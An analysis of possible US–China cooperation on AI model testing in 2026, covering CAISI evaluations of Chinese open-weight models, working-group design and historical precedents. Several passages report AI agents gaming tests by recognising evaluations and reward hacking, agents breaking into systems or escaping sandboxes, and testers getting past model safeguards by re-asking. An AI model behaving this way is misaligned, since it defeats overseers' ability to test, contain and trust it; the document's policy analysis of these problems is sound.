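The same document roughly follows the division in the table. It describes a public hacking test in some detail, including the software under attack, the number of flaws and how the testers scored each attack. It describes the biology test in two sentences, disclosing only that CAISI wrote the questions, keeps them private and measured how willingly and fully the model answered, not whether it was right. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's safety institute recommends such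 "selective disclosure" to evaluators in general. Rivals can thus safely tell each other roughly what careful testers already publish.

However, neither side can check the other's summary. If Washington says that a new American model stayed below the threshold, Beijing has to take its word. The two sides could make such claims a little easier to trust by first testing the same open-weight model on the same harmless problems. Matching scores would be evidence that both know how to run a test, but not that they are honest about what they keep secret. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early work on secure systems that can run a test without disclosing its questions.

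### Joint tests without China

Several governments already test models together. Their International Network of AI Safety Institutes dates from 2024, and its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* sets out plans for joint tests and says members might share results from their domestic tests.

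China was not a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described its part in the joint tests as uncertain, and it was still not listed as a member in 2026. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the American think tank IAPS, anticipated that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the Chinese government. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports on a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, after which the network changed its name and concentrated on the science of measurement. That narrower purpose might make it easier to invite Chinese scientists, but no member is known to have proposed inviting them.

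The network has held at least three joint exercises. The United States took part in the first, in November 2024. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the United States among the participants in the second, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages.

The third exercise tested AI agents, and again neither the United States nor China took part. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the institutes cared more about how to run such tests than about which model did best, and they kept the models anonymous. One part used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether agents would leak private information or help with fraud. Another used two public hacking tests.

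Their lessons are the kind of thing that officials could compare without much risk:

- Models that graded the agents' behaviour disagreed with human graders in about 23% to 28% of cases, and were usually too lenient.
- One model did worse as testers raised a setting that makes its output more random. Another hardly changed.
- Doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes, though a stronger model might have used the allowance better.
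- Software faults interfered with between 13% and 40% of the hacking tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may have understated their ability.

None of this helps anyone build a weapon, but a tester who doesn't know it could easily declare a dangerous model safe. One of the nine languages was Mandarin Chinese, and Chinese testers would obviously have helped with it. Bucknall and colleagues consider testing in many languages one of the clearest benefits of working together.

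In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice. It covers choosing a test, making results comparable, improving elicitation and keeping records. The guide is public, so Chinese officials can read it without a dialogue. In a meeting, American testers could explain the reasoning behind it, including what they tried first and why it failed.

### American tests of Chinese models

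CAISI has repeatedly tested Chinese models without an agreement with Beijing. It can do so because many leading Chinese companies release their models' weights. For example, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) announced the first of these assessments, which found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and criticised their censorship. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model up to then. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as an American model from December 2025.

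These reports are useful for safety, but they also compare the US and Chinese AI industries, so a Chinese reader could reasonably suspect the motive behind them. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder wrote that CAISI probably had a political agenda. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the gap between the two countries growing, while an independent index showed it staying about the same.

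The disagreement could result from the choice of tests rather than bias. Scores vary for technical reasons even within one agency. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on a public hacking test in its own assessment, while the joint report with Britain later that month scored it at 24% on the same test. A difference this size matters little unless a government uses the score to decide whether a company may release a model.

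Americans can download China's leading open models and test them however they like, but Chinese testers cannot download the strongest American models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially offers its services in mainland China. If the aim is to examine the other side's models, Washington therefore needs an exchange less than Beijing does. But it lacks information about Chinese models before their release and about what Chinese companies found in their own tests.

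Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint testing is risky when one side has to give the other special access to its models or systems. The open models also avoid this problem, because both institutes could download GLM-5.2 and test it on their own systems.

### Testing in China

China's required checks before release deal mostly with what a chatbot says, but some of the methods could be used in other tests. Under a Chinese technical standard from February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. Checking for both too many and too few refusals would also make sense when testing models on biology.

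Tests for catastrophic dangers come more from research institutions. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with two kinds of threshold, a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" that no model should cross. The laboratory also tested then-recent models for abilities such as hacking and self-replication and found that none crossed a red line, but those models are now well out of date. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* also highlights the laboratory's safety evaluations.

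CnAISDA, China's official counterpart to the foreign institutes, may be less useful for this purpose than its role suggests. The Carnegie Endowment found in June 2025 that it mainly represented China abroad and did not seem designed to test frontier models itself. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* said that October that it had leading experts but faced obstacles to its influence.

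Chinese government agencies have since become more active. On 18 May 2026, China's national computer emergency response team announced an initiative to test the cybersecurity of AI, guided by the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026). The initiative may be a closer match for CAISI's own hacking tests than the chatbot rules are.

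Chinese companies disclose less. Seventeen of them signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a research academy under the industry ministry, Bucknall and colleagues note. But many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests, according to Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (*If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*). Some have admitted in technical papers that agents misused network access or crashed internal systems. The Chinese government could exchange summaries of internal safety tests only if it persuaded or ordered companies to hand them over.

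### Models that notice the test

Testers in both countries face models that can recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a good result doesn't show how it will behave after release. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models showed almost none of this awareness at first but came close to American ones within a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably fictional.

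Agents also cheat on tests by finding ways to score well without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. According to Colville, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba wrote in June 2026 that reward hacking could not simply be patched. OpenAI named it as a main cause of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

These problems are probably the best subjects for a first serious exchange between specialists, because neither side has solved them and a solution would mostly make tests more trustworthy. The specialists would still need some discretion about publishing examples of realistic test situations, because developers may end up training models on them, and the models will then learn to recognise those situations too.

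Washington has a particular interest in model testing because many American businesses use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the behaviour and security of these models could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations might miss. It proposed building American alternatives and tracking where the Chinese models are used. Better tests would help with the tracking.

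### Keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists

Both governments say they don't want non-state actors to misuse powerful models. Their interests seem to overlap more here than on any other subject, but how much officials can share still depends on how those actors get the models.

Someone could steal a closed model's weights. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop common standards for protecting weights and ways for an outsider to check the protection without seeing the weights. They compare this to nuclear inspections. But American companies fear theft by the Chinese state, among others. A company would be foolish to describe its defences to officials from a government it suspects of trying to get past them, so the two sides could discuss only general standards.

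Someone could also use an AI model to find an unknown flaw in common software. Chinese and American hospitals run much of the same software, so fixing the flaw quickly would make both countries safer. But both governments also use such flaws for spying. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Z.ai kept a public list of flaws that GLM-5.3 had identified, which it said were already public, but later took the list down. Its website now says that future findings will go through state databases, according to Colville. American agencies also keep some flaws secret. Both countries have a strong interest in fixing these flaws, but neither would share almost any of them early enough to help the other.

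A criminal could also download an open-weight model, which is the easiest route. CAISI warns that users who run such a model themselves can remove its safeguards. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 left the built-in safeguards in place, so it measured only how easily someone could misuse the model with clever instructions, and a determined criminal could do more. Even with those safeguards, the model refused none of ten tasks that involved building software attacks. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* reports that British testers got past DeepSeek's safeguards on hacking by asking again.

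These models can already be cheap and effective tools. In November 2026 the Israeli firm A Security tested seven models on web applications with planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, at $0.81 each, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85 per flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The firm wrote the test itself and left out some costs, and several of the American models were not their makers' best, but a small gang could still afford to use DeepSeek's model this way.

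The two governments can share work on open-weight models, since these are public and each side can test them freely. They could compare results, agree on how to test a model with its safeguards removed, and describe what a developer should check before releasing weights, which can never be recalled. Agreeing on a threshold for withholding weights would be much harder. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that China was weighing the security risks of these models against its innovation strategy, and that analysts thought a change in regulation might be close. At a conference the same month, Xi publicly endorsed "open source and openness". ASPI cautions that this is an old official slogan with a broader meaning than releasing weights, but two days into the conference Alibaba announced that its next model would be open, unlike the previous one.

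A strict rule would thus hurt China more than the United States, because Chinese companies rely more on open releases. Chinese officials may also suspect that the Americans want to close off the market in which China does best. The House Homeland Security Committee gives them reason to, since it describes open-weight distribution as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. But Chinese banks and power companies are as vulnerable as American ones to a criminal using GLM-5.3, and that may eventually matter more to Beijing than anything Bessent says about "dangerous" Chinese models.

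### Does safety knowledge help the rival?

Sceptics in Washington object that safety knowledge also makes models more capable, and they have good examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers they prefer. Developers use this method to make models safer, but it also makes them more useful. Someone who knows how to bring out a model's hidden abilities for a test can also do so for customers or an army.

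The sceptics also distrust China as a partner. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies said that Chinese developers had aggressively extracted capabilities from advanced American models. In The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile". With a gap that small, even modest help to Chinese developers might matter.

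The usual reply, and a good one, is that the risk depends on what the two sides share. A Chinese company gains nothing commercially from knowing how CAISI words a threshold or checks a grader for mistakes. Much of the rest is already public, and not all of it comes from America. For example, the American testers raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by copying instructions that Z.ai had published. The reply doesn't hold for new elicitation methods or for automated systems that search for ways past a model's safeguards, which Washington has good reason to keep to itself.

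Washington may also learn more than it reveals, since discussing testing is a good way to get the kind of insight into China that former officials described to Chow. If Chinese testers described how they test models for hacking ability, the Americans would learn how seriously Beijing takes the danger and perhaps what it has missed.

Some sceptics would accept sharing once America has a safer lead. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the British institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow AI development, and nobody gave her a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). If sceptics of sharing never consider the lead large enough either, they will never agree to share.

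The case for sharing is strongest when the knowledge would make a rival's model safer for everyone but hardly any more capable. For instance, American specialists could explain in general terms how developers remove dangerous biology from training data. Filtering the data for a Chinese open-weight model this way would make it slightly worse at biology, and users would find the filtering harder to undo than a model's learned refusals.

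## Who leads, who attends and how the work is organised

White House and foreign ministry officials ran the AI talks of 2024. In 2026 Bessent and He Lifeng took over and made AI part of the trade consultations. This gave the talks more powerful leaders and a more regular schedule. The public record shows no standing group of technical specialists in 2024 or 2026. When the United States has done technical work with a rival, specialists with a narrow task have usually done it. The two governments could add such a group without replacing Bessent or He.

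### Seven choices

Suppose officials want to compare how each country keeps an AI agent inside a sandbox, a closed test environment that the agent shouldn't be able to leave. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed exchanges of this kind at the Brookings event in October, China Daily reported. How far the officials get depends partly on seven choices about organisation:

1. Which ministry leads. A treasury will probably ask what an escaped agent could do to banks, and a defence ministry what it could do to military networks. The leading ministry also has a large say in who attends.
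2. What the written mandate requires. Delegates who only have to "exchange views" have done their job once both sides have spoken. If they have to deliver a list of known sandbox failures by March, someone has to find out what those failures are.
3. How many delegates are specialists. A diplomat can report that American sandboxes are secure. An engineer who has built one can explain how an agent got out, and will notice if the other side's answer makes no sense.
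4. Whether a working group continues between the main meetings. Without one, nobody follows up the questions that the last session left open.
5. How often the delegates meet. At a yearly meeting they would mostly discuss models that developers had already replaced.
6. What stays confidential. Engineers won't describe an embarrassing failure if they expect to read about it in a readout. But if the governments publish nothing at all, outsiders can't tell whether the group does any work.
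7. What happens during a political dispute. If the next meeting has no date, either government can end the talks simply by not arranging one.

The same governments can write very different mandates in the same week. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the White House fact sheet on Xi's visit in September. The fact sheet announces a working group on "market access barriers in the agricultural sector" under the Board of Trade, the new body that manages trade in non-sensitive goods. On AI, the two governments promised to exchange views but announced no working group. Officials in the farm group therefore have a rough idea of what they are supposed to remove, while those in the AI dialogue have only a subject to discuss.

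### Geneva and New York compared

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American leads | Tarun Chhabra (National Security Council), Seth Center (State Department) | Scott Bessent (Treasury) |
| Chinese lead | Yang Tao (Foreign Ministry) | Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| Setting | A separate meeting on AI | A round of trade consultations |
| Published mandate | The presidents' agreement to hold talks | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
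| Agencies with AI expertise | US Commerce Department; China's science and industry ministries and internet regulator | None named |
| Standing technical group | None announced | None announced |
| Later sessions | None before Biden left office | One due by the end of November, unconfirmed |
| Protection from suspension | None published | None published |

On paper, Geneva was the better staffed of the two, but neither government has reported a technical result.

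Center later gave his explanation in an NPR interview, which WVIA published as *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He said the delegations met in Geneva "to try and frame an agenda", so six months after Woodside they still had no agreed list of subjects. He also said the Americans took the presidents' mandate seriously, while the Chinese were professional and courteous but preferred their "standard diplomatic playbook".

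Center led one of the two delegations, and no Chinese delegate has published a reply. His complaint is believable but incomplete. Yang Tao's department handles relations with North America, so its diplomats would naturally treat AI as one more item in the relationship. But the specialist ministries also attended, and their officials may have had little to do except listen if nobody had told them which technical question to answer.

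The public record of the New York talks names only senior trade and finance officials. The Business Times lists Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, He Lifeng and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Li said a working group would continue the next day, but the newspaper doesn't specify whether the group would discuss AI. Other officials attended, and some may have known a good deal about AI, but neither government has said so.

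### The case for the trade setting

Bessent and Vice Premier He can each take a question directly to their president. The vice premier belongs to the Politburo, the roughly two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party, and outranks the ministers whose departments regulate AI. Such seniority matters particularly in Beijing. Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the October event that Chinese officials need a "green light from the top" before they can start talking, and a vice premier's presence shows them that they have it.

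Access to the presidents would also help in an emergency. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Bessent can call Trump, while someone of Center's rank would have had to go through several other people.

Unlike the Geneva talks, the trade consultations have become regular. The September session was the eighth round, according to Wallstreetcn, and the first was in May 2025, so the teams had met about every two months. If Bessent and He are already meeting about tariffs, they can discuss AI without first persuading their governments to arrange a special meeting.

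According to ABP Live, Greer told Al Jazeera in September that most governments have no dedicated AI department, so it isn't obvious whom another country should contact. He compared the need for a clear point of contact to the Cold War link between the Kremlin and the White House. Finance ministries, defence ministries and central banks have obvious counterparts abroad, but for AI somebody has to choose the pair. It makes sense to choose two men who already know each other.

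This solves Greer's problem only at the most senior level. The Treasury secretary will not personally monitor the incident channel around the clock, and in November EconoTimes found that public statements still did not specify who would staff it. Both countries have working-level offices that deal with AI, but their powers and staff don't match.

Bessent can also make other departments act, as he showed with the November rule on remote access to chips. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that he pushed for action for months, against advisers wary of a commercial fight with Beijing, and got his way hours before leaving for Asia. A leader with that much influence could presumably order a technical exchange, though the rule is weak evidence for this because he used his influence to restrict China.

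### The case against it

The obvious weakness is that the Treasury lacks model testers. It has economists, sanctions lawyers and bank supervisors, but the government's model testers work at CAISI, in the Commerce Department. Bessent would therefore need to borrow specialists from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to compare testing methods with China. The Los Angeles Times describes the recent chip rule as a defeat for Lutnick, who had wanted a less restrictive policy than Bessent. Lutnick may lend the specialists willingly, and nothing suggests that he has refused, but CAISI officials might reasonably wait to see who is in charge.

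He Lifeng's trade team has a similar gap. Its members come mainly from the commerce and finance ministries, while the people who register AI services or study dangerous models work elsewhere. He is senior enough to summon them. According to UDN, the two teams prepared the November session within the trade mechanism and discussed who should take part, which would have been the time to bring in these specialists.

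The leaders of the talks also have to deal with tariffs, which leaves them less time for AI. After meeting He in New York, Bessent said they had discussed the trade truce between their countries, which was due to expire on 10 November, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. The Business Times reported that Washington had delayed an announcement of new tariffs until after the summit. With so much money at stake, neither man probably spent much time preparing technical questions about AI, such as questions about sandboxes.

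Export controls are officially off the agenda, but Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "will certainly bring them up". A trade setting makes this easier because He Lifeng is responsible for China's objections to American chip rules. A Chinese scientist in a separate technical meeting could more easily leave the matter to someone else.

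Bessent's second role adds to the difficulty. The Los Angeles Times calls him an "enforcer" who takes a harder line with China than Trump wants to take himself. An official told the paper that Bessent planned to raise the Nvidia spying affair in his own meetings in Shenzhen. Bessent later said that Jensen Huang had not come up. He may have chosen not to raise the affair to protect the talks, or the official may have been wrong.

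Some of these problems would exist under any lead. The State Department and the National Security Council don't test models either, and in Geneva Chinese diplomats also complained about export restrictions. Trade talks make it easier to get decisions but harder to discuss how a test works. Specialists may still be able to work under the trade officials, since He Lifeng has overseen a similar arrangement before.

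### Finance, drugs and climate

In September 2023 the US Treasury and its Chinese counterparts set up two working groups, one on economic policy and one on finance. They reported to Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, and to He Lifeng. The finance group brought together the Treasury, China's central bank and regulators from both countries. The regulators reportedly ran an exercise on what they would do if a large bank failed. By August 2024 the group had met five times, and that month the two sides exchanged letters naming the officials each should contact during financial stress.

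A group under He produced a contact list in less than a year, and the AI incident channel needs something close to that. The task is somewhat harder for AI, because bank supervisors in the two countries do similar jobs and had known each other for years through international committees, and both governments already agreed on roughly what a bank failure is.

Drug control is a harder case because the two governments blame each other for the problem. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in 2023 to resume cooperation, and Washington lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute, as Beijing had demanded. A counternarcotics working group met in Beijing in January 2024. That September China began to control three chemicals that traffickers use to make fentanyl. Trump angered Beijing by imposing tariffs over fentanyl in 2025, but China still put more chemicals under control that summer.

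According to the September 2026 fact sheet, China had restricted a class of deadly drugs called orphines and introduced export controls on two more fentanyl precursors. Its police had also arrested 21 people in August on information from American law enforcement. No working group appears in the fact sheet, so the police may have arranged this directly. In each case, specialists could name a chemical or a suspect, and China could then act under its own law without signing anything with Washington.

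Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University described a similar aim for AI, telling VOA that the two governments should discuss the risks and what each can do about them within its own system. For example, a Chinese regulator who learned of a dangerous flaw in a type of sandbox could require Chinese companies to fix it without having to describe this as a concession to the United States.

The climate working group had a much broader subject and more trouble getting started. The two governments agreed on it in Glasgow in November 2021, but China suspended climate talks the following August. The group began work only after the climate envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, reached a new agreement in November 2023. The two governments promised that their 2035 climate targets would cover all greenhouse gases, and they hosted meetings where methane specialists exchanged ideas. Most of the published results,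 however, were political promises. Trump then withdrew the United States from the Paris climate agreement, and no later meeting of the group is publicly known.

Kerry and Xie had negotiated with each other for many years, and people on both sides credited their friendship with keeping the two governments talking about climate. Both had left their posts by early 2024. The AI dialogue also depends heavily on two people, and one of them, Bessent, will eventually leave his post as Treasury secretary.

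### Nuclear specialists

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 went much further. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify it until 1990, mainly because American officials doubted they could tell whether a Soviet test had stayed below the limit.

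Soviet specialists preferred to measure an explosion by seismology, which estimates its size from how strongly the ground shakes at distant stations. The rock around the bomb also affects the shaking, so explosions of different sizes can produce the same reading at different sites. The Americans wanted to lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. Soviet officials disliked having American equipment so near their weapons.

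Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in December 1987 to try both methods. On 17 August 1988, Soviet and American specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada. On 14 September, they did the same for a Soviet explosion at the test site in Kazakhstan. The two governments used what they had learned to write detailed verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990. The rules let the testing country install equipment that kept the cables from picking up information about the bomb's design.

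Reagan and Gorbachev had given the specialists one disagreement and a way to get data on it. For a few months, the two sides argued about cables and rock instead of whether the other was cheating. Scientists outside government had also helped make the idea of foreign instruments less shocking. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed seismic equipment near the Soviet site.

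In a more modest effort in the 1990s, staff from the American nuclear laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. They mostly discussed how to guard and keep track of nuclear material. This was a sensible subject because both countries wanted to prevent theft and could discuss locks, cameras and seals without discussing warheads. In 1998 the two sides jointly demonstrated such equipment near Beijing.

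The exchanges ended the next year, because few American officials wanted to defend visits by Chinese weapons designers after the Cox report. In that report, a committee of the US House of Representatives chaired by Christopher Cox said that China had stolen designs for American nuclear weapons, partly through scientific contacts with the laboratories. China denied it. The best-known suspected theft, of information on the W-88 warhead, probably dated from the 1980s, before the exchange programme began.

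Cooperation on nuclear security later resumed through the US Department of Energy and China's civilian atomic energy authority. In 2016 the two countries opened a training centre in Beijing. The subject had barely changed, but working with a civilian Chinese agency made the cooperation easier to defend in Washington.

AI talks are vulnerable in the same way. If CAISI testers had been meeting a Chinese laboratory every month when the Nvidia affair became public, members of Congress would have asked what the Chinese had learned. The testers would have needed a good answer ready, such as a complete list of what they had shared.

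### The science agreement and the farm group

The US–China science and technology agreement lets agencies set up their own projects. Its greatest success came in the 1990s, when American and Chinese health researchers followed almost 250,000 pregnancies and showed that folic acid greatly reduces the risk of spina bifida and related birth defects. The researchers were studying a single question, and Chinese health workers could collect data on a scale that would have been very hard to match in the United States.

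The version that the governments signed in December 2024 runs for five years and adds rules on researchers' safety and equal access to data. It leaves out AI and other critical technologies, which probably helped the agreement survive, but still covers subjects such as weather and influenza. No major joint project under the new text has become public. The agreement is a little discouraging for the AI dialogue, because the negotiators protected scientific cooperation by removing the subject that the dialogue covers.

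The Board of Trade's farm group is the most recent case. At its first meeting, in late November 2026, officials discussed product regulation, market access and trade, and promised to stay in touch through the group, Anews reports. They announced no concrete agreement, but the meeting lasted only two days.

Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels* quotes Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong, who said at one briefing that China "firmly opposes" recent American restrictions and that the farm group would meet soon. The group met days later. Farm trade is much less sensitive than AI, though, so the working group may have had little to do with talks continuing despite the dispute.

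### What the cases have in common

| Case | Specialists took part | Narrow task | Continuing group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the treaty rules were ready | Two jointly measured explosions; verification rules |
| US–China laboratory exchanges | Yes | Yes | Yes, until 1999 | Joint equipment demonstration |
| Financial working group | Yes | Partly | Yes | Crisis exercise; contact list |
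| Counternarcotics | Yes | Yes | Yes, with interruptions | Controls on chemicals; arrests |
| Climate working group | Yes | No | Yes, after a long delay | Meetings on methane; promises on targets |
| Science agreement | Yes | Project by project | Depends on the project | Folic acid study, under the older version |
| Farm working group | Not published | Yes | Yes | No agreement reported so far |

The most technical results came from specialists who met more than once and had a question they could answer with data. The choice of lead ministry can't be decisive, because weapons laboratories, police forces and a finance ministry all did some technical work.

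Working groups may not have caused the technical cooperation in these cases, because governments tend to set one up when they already expect to agree. Reagan and Gorbachev ordered the Joint Verification Experiment at the same summit where they signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles, and by then they might well have found another way to settle the argument about testing. Failed groups also leave fewer records, so a list of famous cases makes working groups look more effective than they are. AI also differs from the subjects other groups have handled. A fentanyl precursor is the same substance in both countries, but specialists still disagree about how to measure whether an AI agent is dangerous.

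Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, VOA reported. If he is right, a working group would mostly produce polite summaries. Setting one up would still be an inexpensive way to test his view, since a few dozen specialists and some travel cost very little compared with a tariff dispute.

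### A technical working group under Bessent and He

Sheehan's main hope for the November session was that the two governments would "turn this into a structured ongoing dialogue", according to China Daily. A technical working group would be the simplest way to do it. Bessent and He would approve its tasks and read its reports but wouldn't attend its meetings.

The mandate could be a single sentence directing the group to list, within six months, the known ways in which AI agents have left their test environments and to recommend checks for developers to run. Outsiders could later judge whether the group had completed this task on time. Each delegation might have six people who build or test AI systems, plus a diplomat and a lawyer who knows what the technical members may disclose. Diplomats and lawyers would do most of the talking if they outnumbered the technical members.

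Chan's idea of "selective sharing" would suit the early meetings. He suggested starting with limited information about incidents, including what is already public, and sharing more later. The group could spend its first day on the break-in at Hugging Face. American specialists would explain which published details they think matter, and Chinese specialists would explain what they would have checked. Neither side would need to reveal secrets, and each would learn whether the other had sent people who understood the case.

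James Andrew Lewis thinks arms control is the wrong model and prefers standards, principles and guidelines. The choice of model also affects who should attend. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, and China's industry ministry handles technical standards, so both governments employ people who write such documents.

The governments could publish the group's tasks, dates and participating organisations but keep its discussions confidential. Outsiders would then know whether the group was meeting, and engineers could still admit mistakes. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that the incident channel's durability will depend on how the governments protect sensitive information. The same surely applies to a group that discusses why a safeguard failed.

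A president can always cancel a meeting, but a fixed schedule makes cancelling it a visible decision. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with questions about their missile treaties, and its rules required at least two sessions a year. When Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva missile talks in late 1983, the commission kept meeting. By then the two sides used it largely to accuse each other of violations, but it still gave them a place to raise those complaints. The AI group could likewise set its dates a year ahead and agree that specialists will meet even if Bessent and He postpone their own session.

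Center also wants a formula "to test, press and verify China on any agreements". A working group could start with a simple test, in which both delegations promise to run the same check on a public model and bring the results to the next meeting. Each would then see whether the other had done it. This wouldn't show whether China keeps promises about its secret systems, but if its delegation repeatedly arrived without results, Washington would still have some evidence about its reliability.

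### Links between testing bodies

CAISI could also deal directly with Chinese institutes. Testers would rely less on diplomats and could settle small questions by message instead of waiting for a summit. For example, an American tester might ask how a Chinese laboratory counts a task that an agent completes by cheating, and get an answer the same week. After a few months, testers on each side would know whom to ask about what, which might be as valuable as the answers.

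Finding the right Chinese partner for CAISI is difficult. CnAISDA can provide scientists but can't speak for the regulator, so it may make more sense to match bodies by task than to sign one agreement between the two institutes. CAISI could compare methods with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, discuss security flaws with China's national emergency response team, and leave rules on registration to officials. This would be untidy, but a dispute over one subject, such as a software flaw that both governments wanted to exploit, wouldn't have to stop work on the others.

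Triolo suggests that the technical staff for the incident channel could work through existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. An institute that already exchanges messages with its counterpart would be a natural place for them. But he says each government would first need to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, which a link between institutes would not do.

The way the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s ended is a warning for such links. A direct link is easier to keep quiet than a meeting of ministers, but looks worse if a newspaper discovers that it was kept quiet. CAISI would do better to tell the relevant congressional committees from the beginning and keep a record of every document it shares. It should also start with models and tests that anyone can download, so that critics could check how little the Chinese side had gained.

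Chinese institutes also have reasons to hesitate. CAISI has repeatedly ranked Chinese models behind American ones in its published comparisons, and if a Chinese tester helped it find a flaw, it might publish that flaw in its next report. The two sides could agree not to use material from the exchange in public rankings. CAISI could still test Chinese models independently, as it does now.

### Expert advisers

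A smaller change would be to attach a few scientists to each delegation. They would sit behind the officials, answer questions during breaks and warn their side when a proposal made no technical sense, but they wouldn't negotiate. Unlike participants in Track 2 talks, they would know their government's instructions.

For instance, Bessent might propose that each government report any agent that "escapes". An adviser in the room could quickly point out that agents routinely use the internet with permission, so "escape" would need to mean access that the developer had not allowed. Without an adviser, the officials might agree on the word and discover a year later that they had meant different things.

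Choosing the advisers would be delicate, at least in Washington, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. An OpenAI employee, for example, would have a conflict of interest in advising on whether OpenAI should report more incidents. University researchers have fewer conflicts but may not have seen the newest systems. Former company testers might be a reasonable compromise, as long as they no longer own shares in those companies.

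Expert advice can also become an obstacle if officials treat it as final. In the summer of 1958, scientists from Western and Soviet bloc countries met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 180 stations could detect most nuclear tests. Their governments began to negotiate a test ban that autumn. New American data then suggested that small underground explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. Soviet negotiators resisted reopening a finding that both sides had accepted, and Washington would not rely on it. The resulting treaty, signed in 1963, did not cover underground tests.

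The geology in that dispute changed very little while the diplomats argued, but AI models change every few months. A finding about how to contain an agent could be out of date before officials have translated it. Any group of advisers would therefore need permission to correct its own report, and a date set in advance for doing so.

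## Which subjects should come first, and how many

Most published agendas for the US–China AI Dialogue include the same few dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that escape human control. They differ on whether to add jobs, access to technology, the concerns of other countries, or American chips. The strongest case is for starting with two dangers and leaving chips to the trade talks. Even governments that wanted a much larger agreement would first need the technical work that a short agenda could produce.

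### A few shared dangers, without chips

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make the fullest case for a short agenda in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They list three dangers: models that help with cyberattacks, models that help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models whose mistakes could cripple critical infrastructure. Under their proposal, specialists from the two countries would share how they test for and reduce these dangers, and neither government would owe anything in return. The agenda would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to stop releasing open models.

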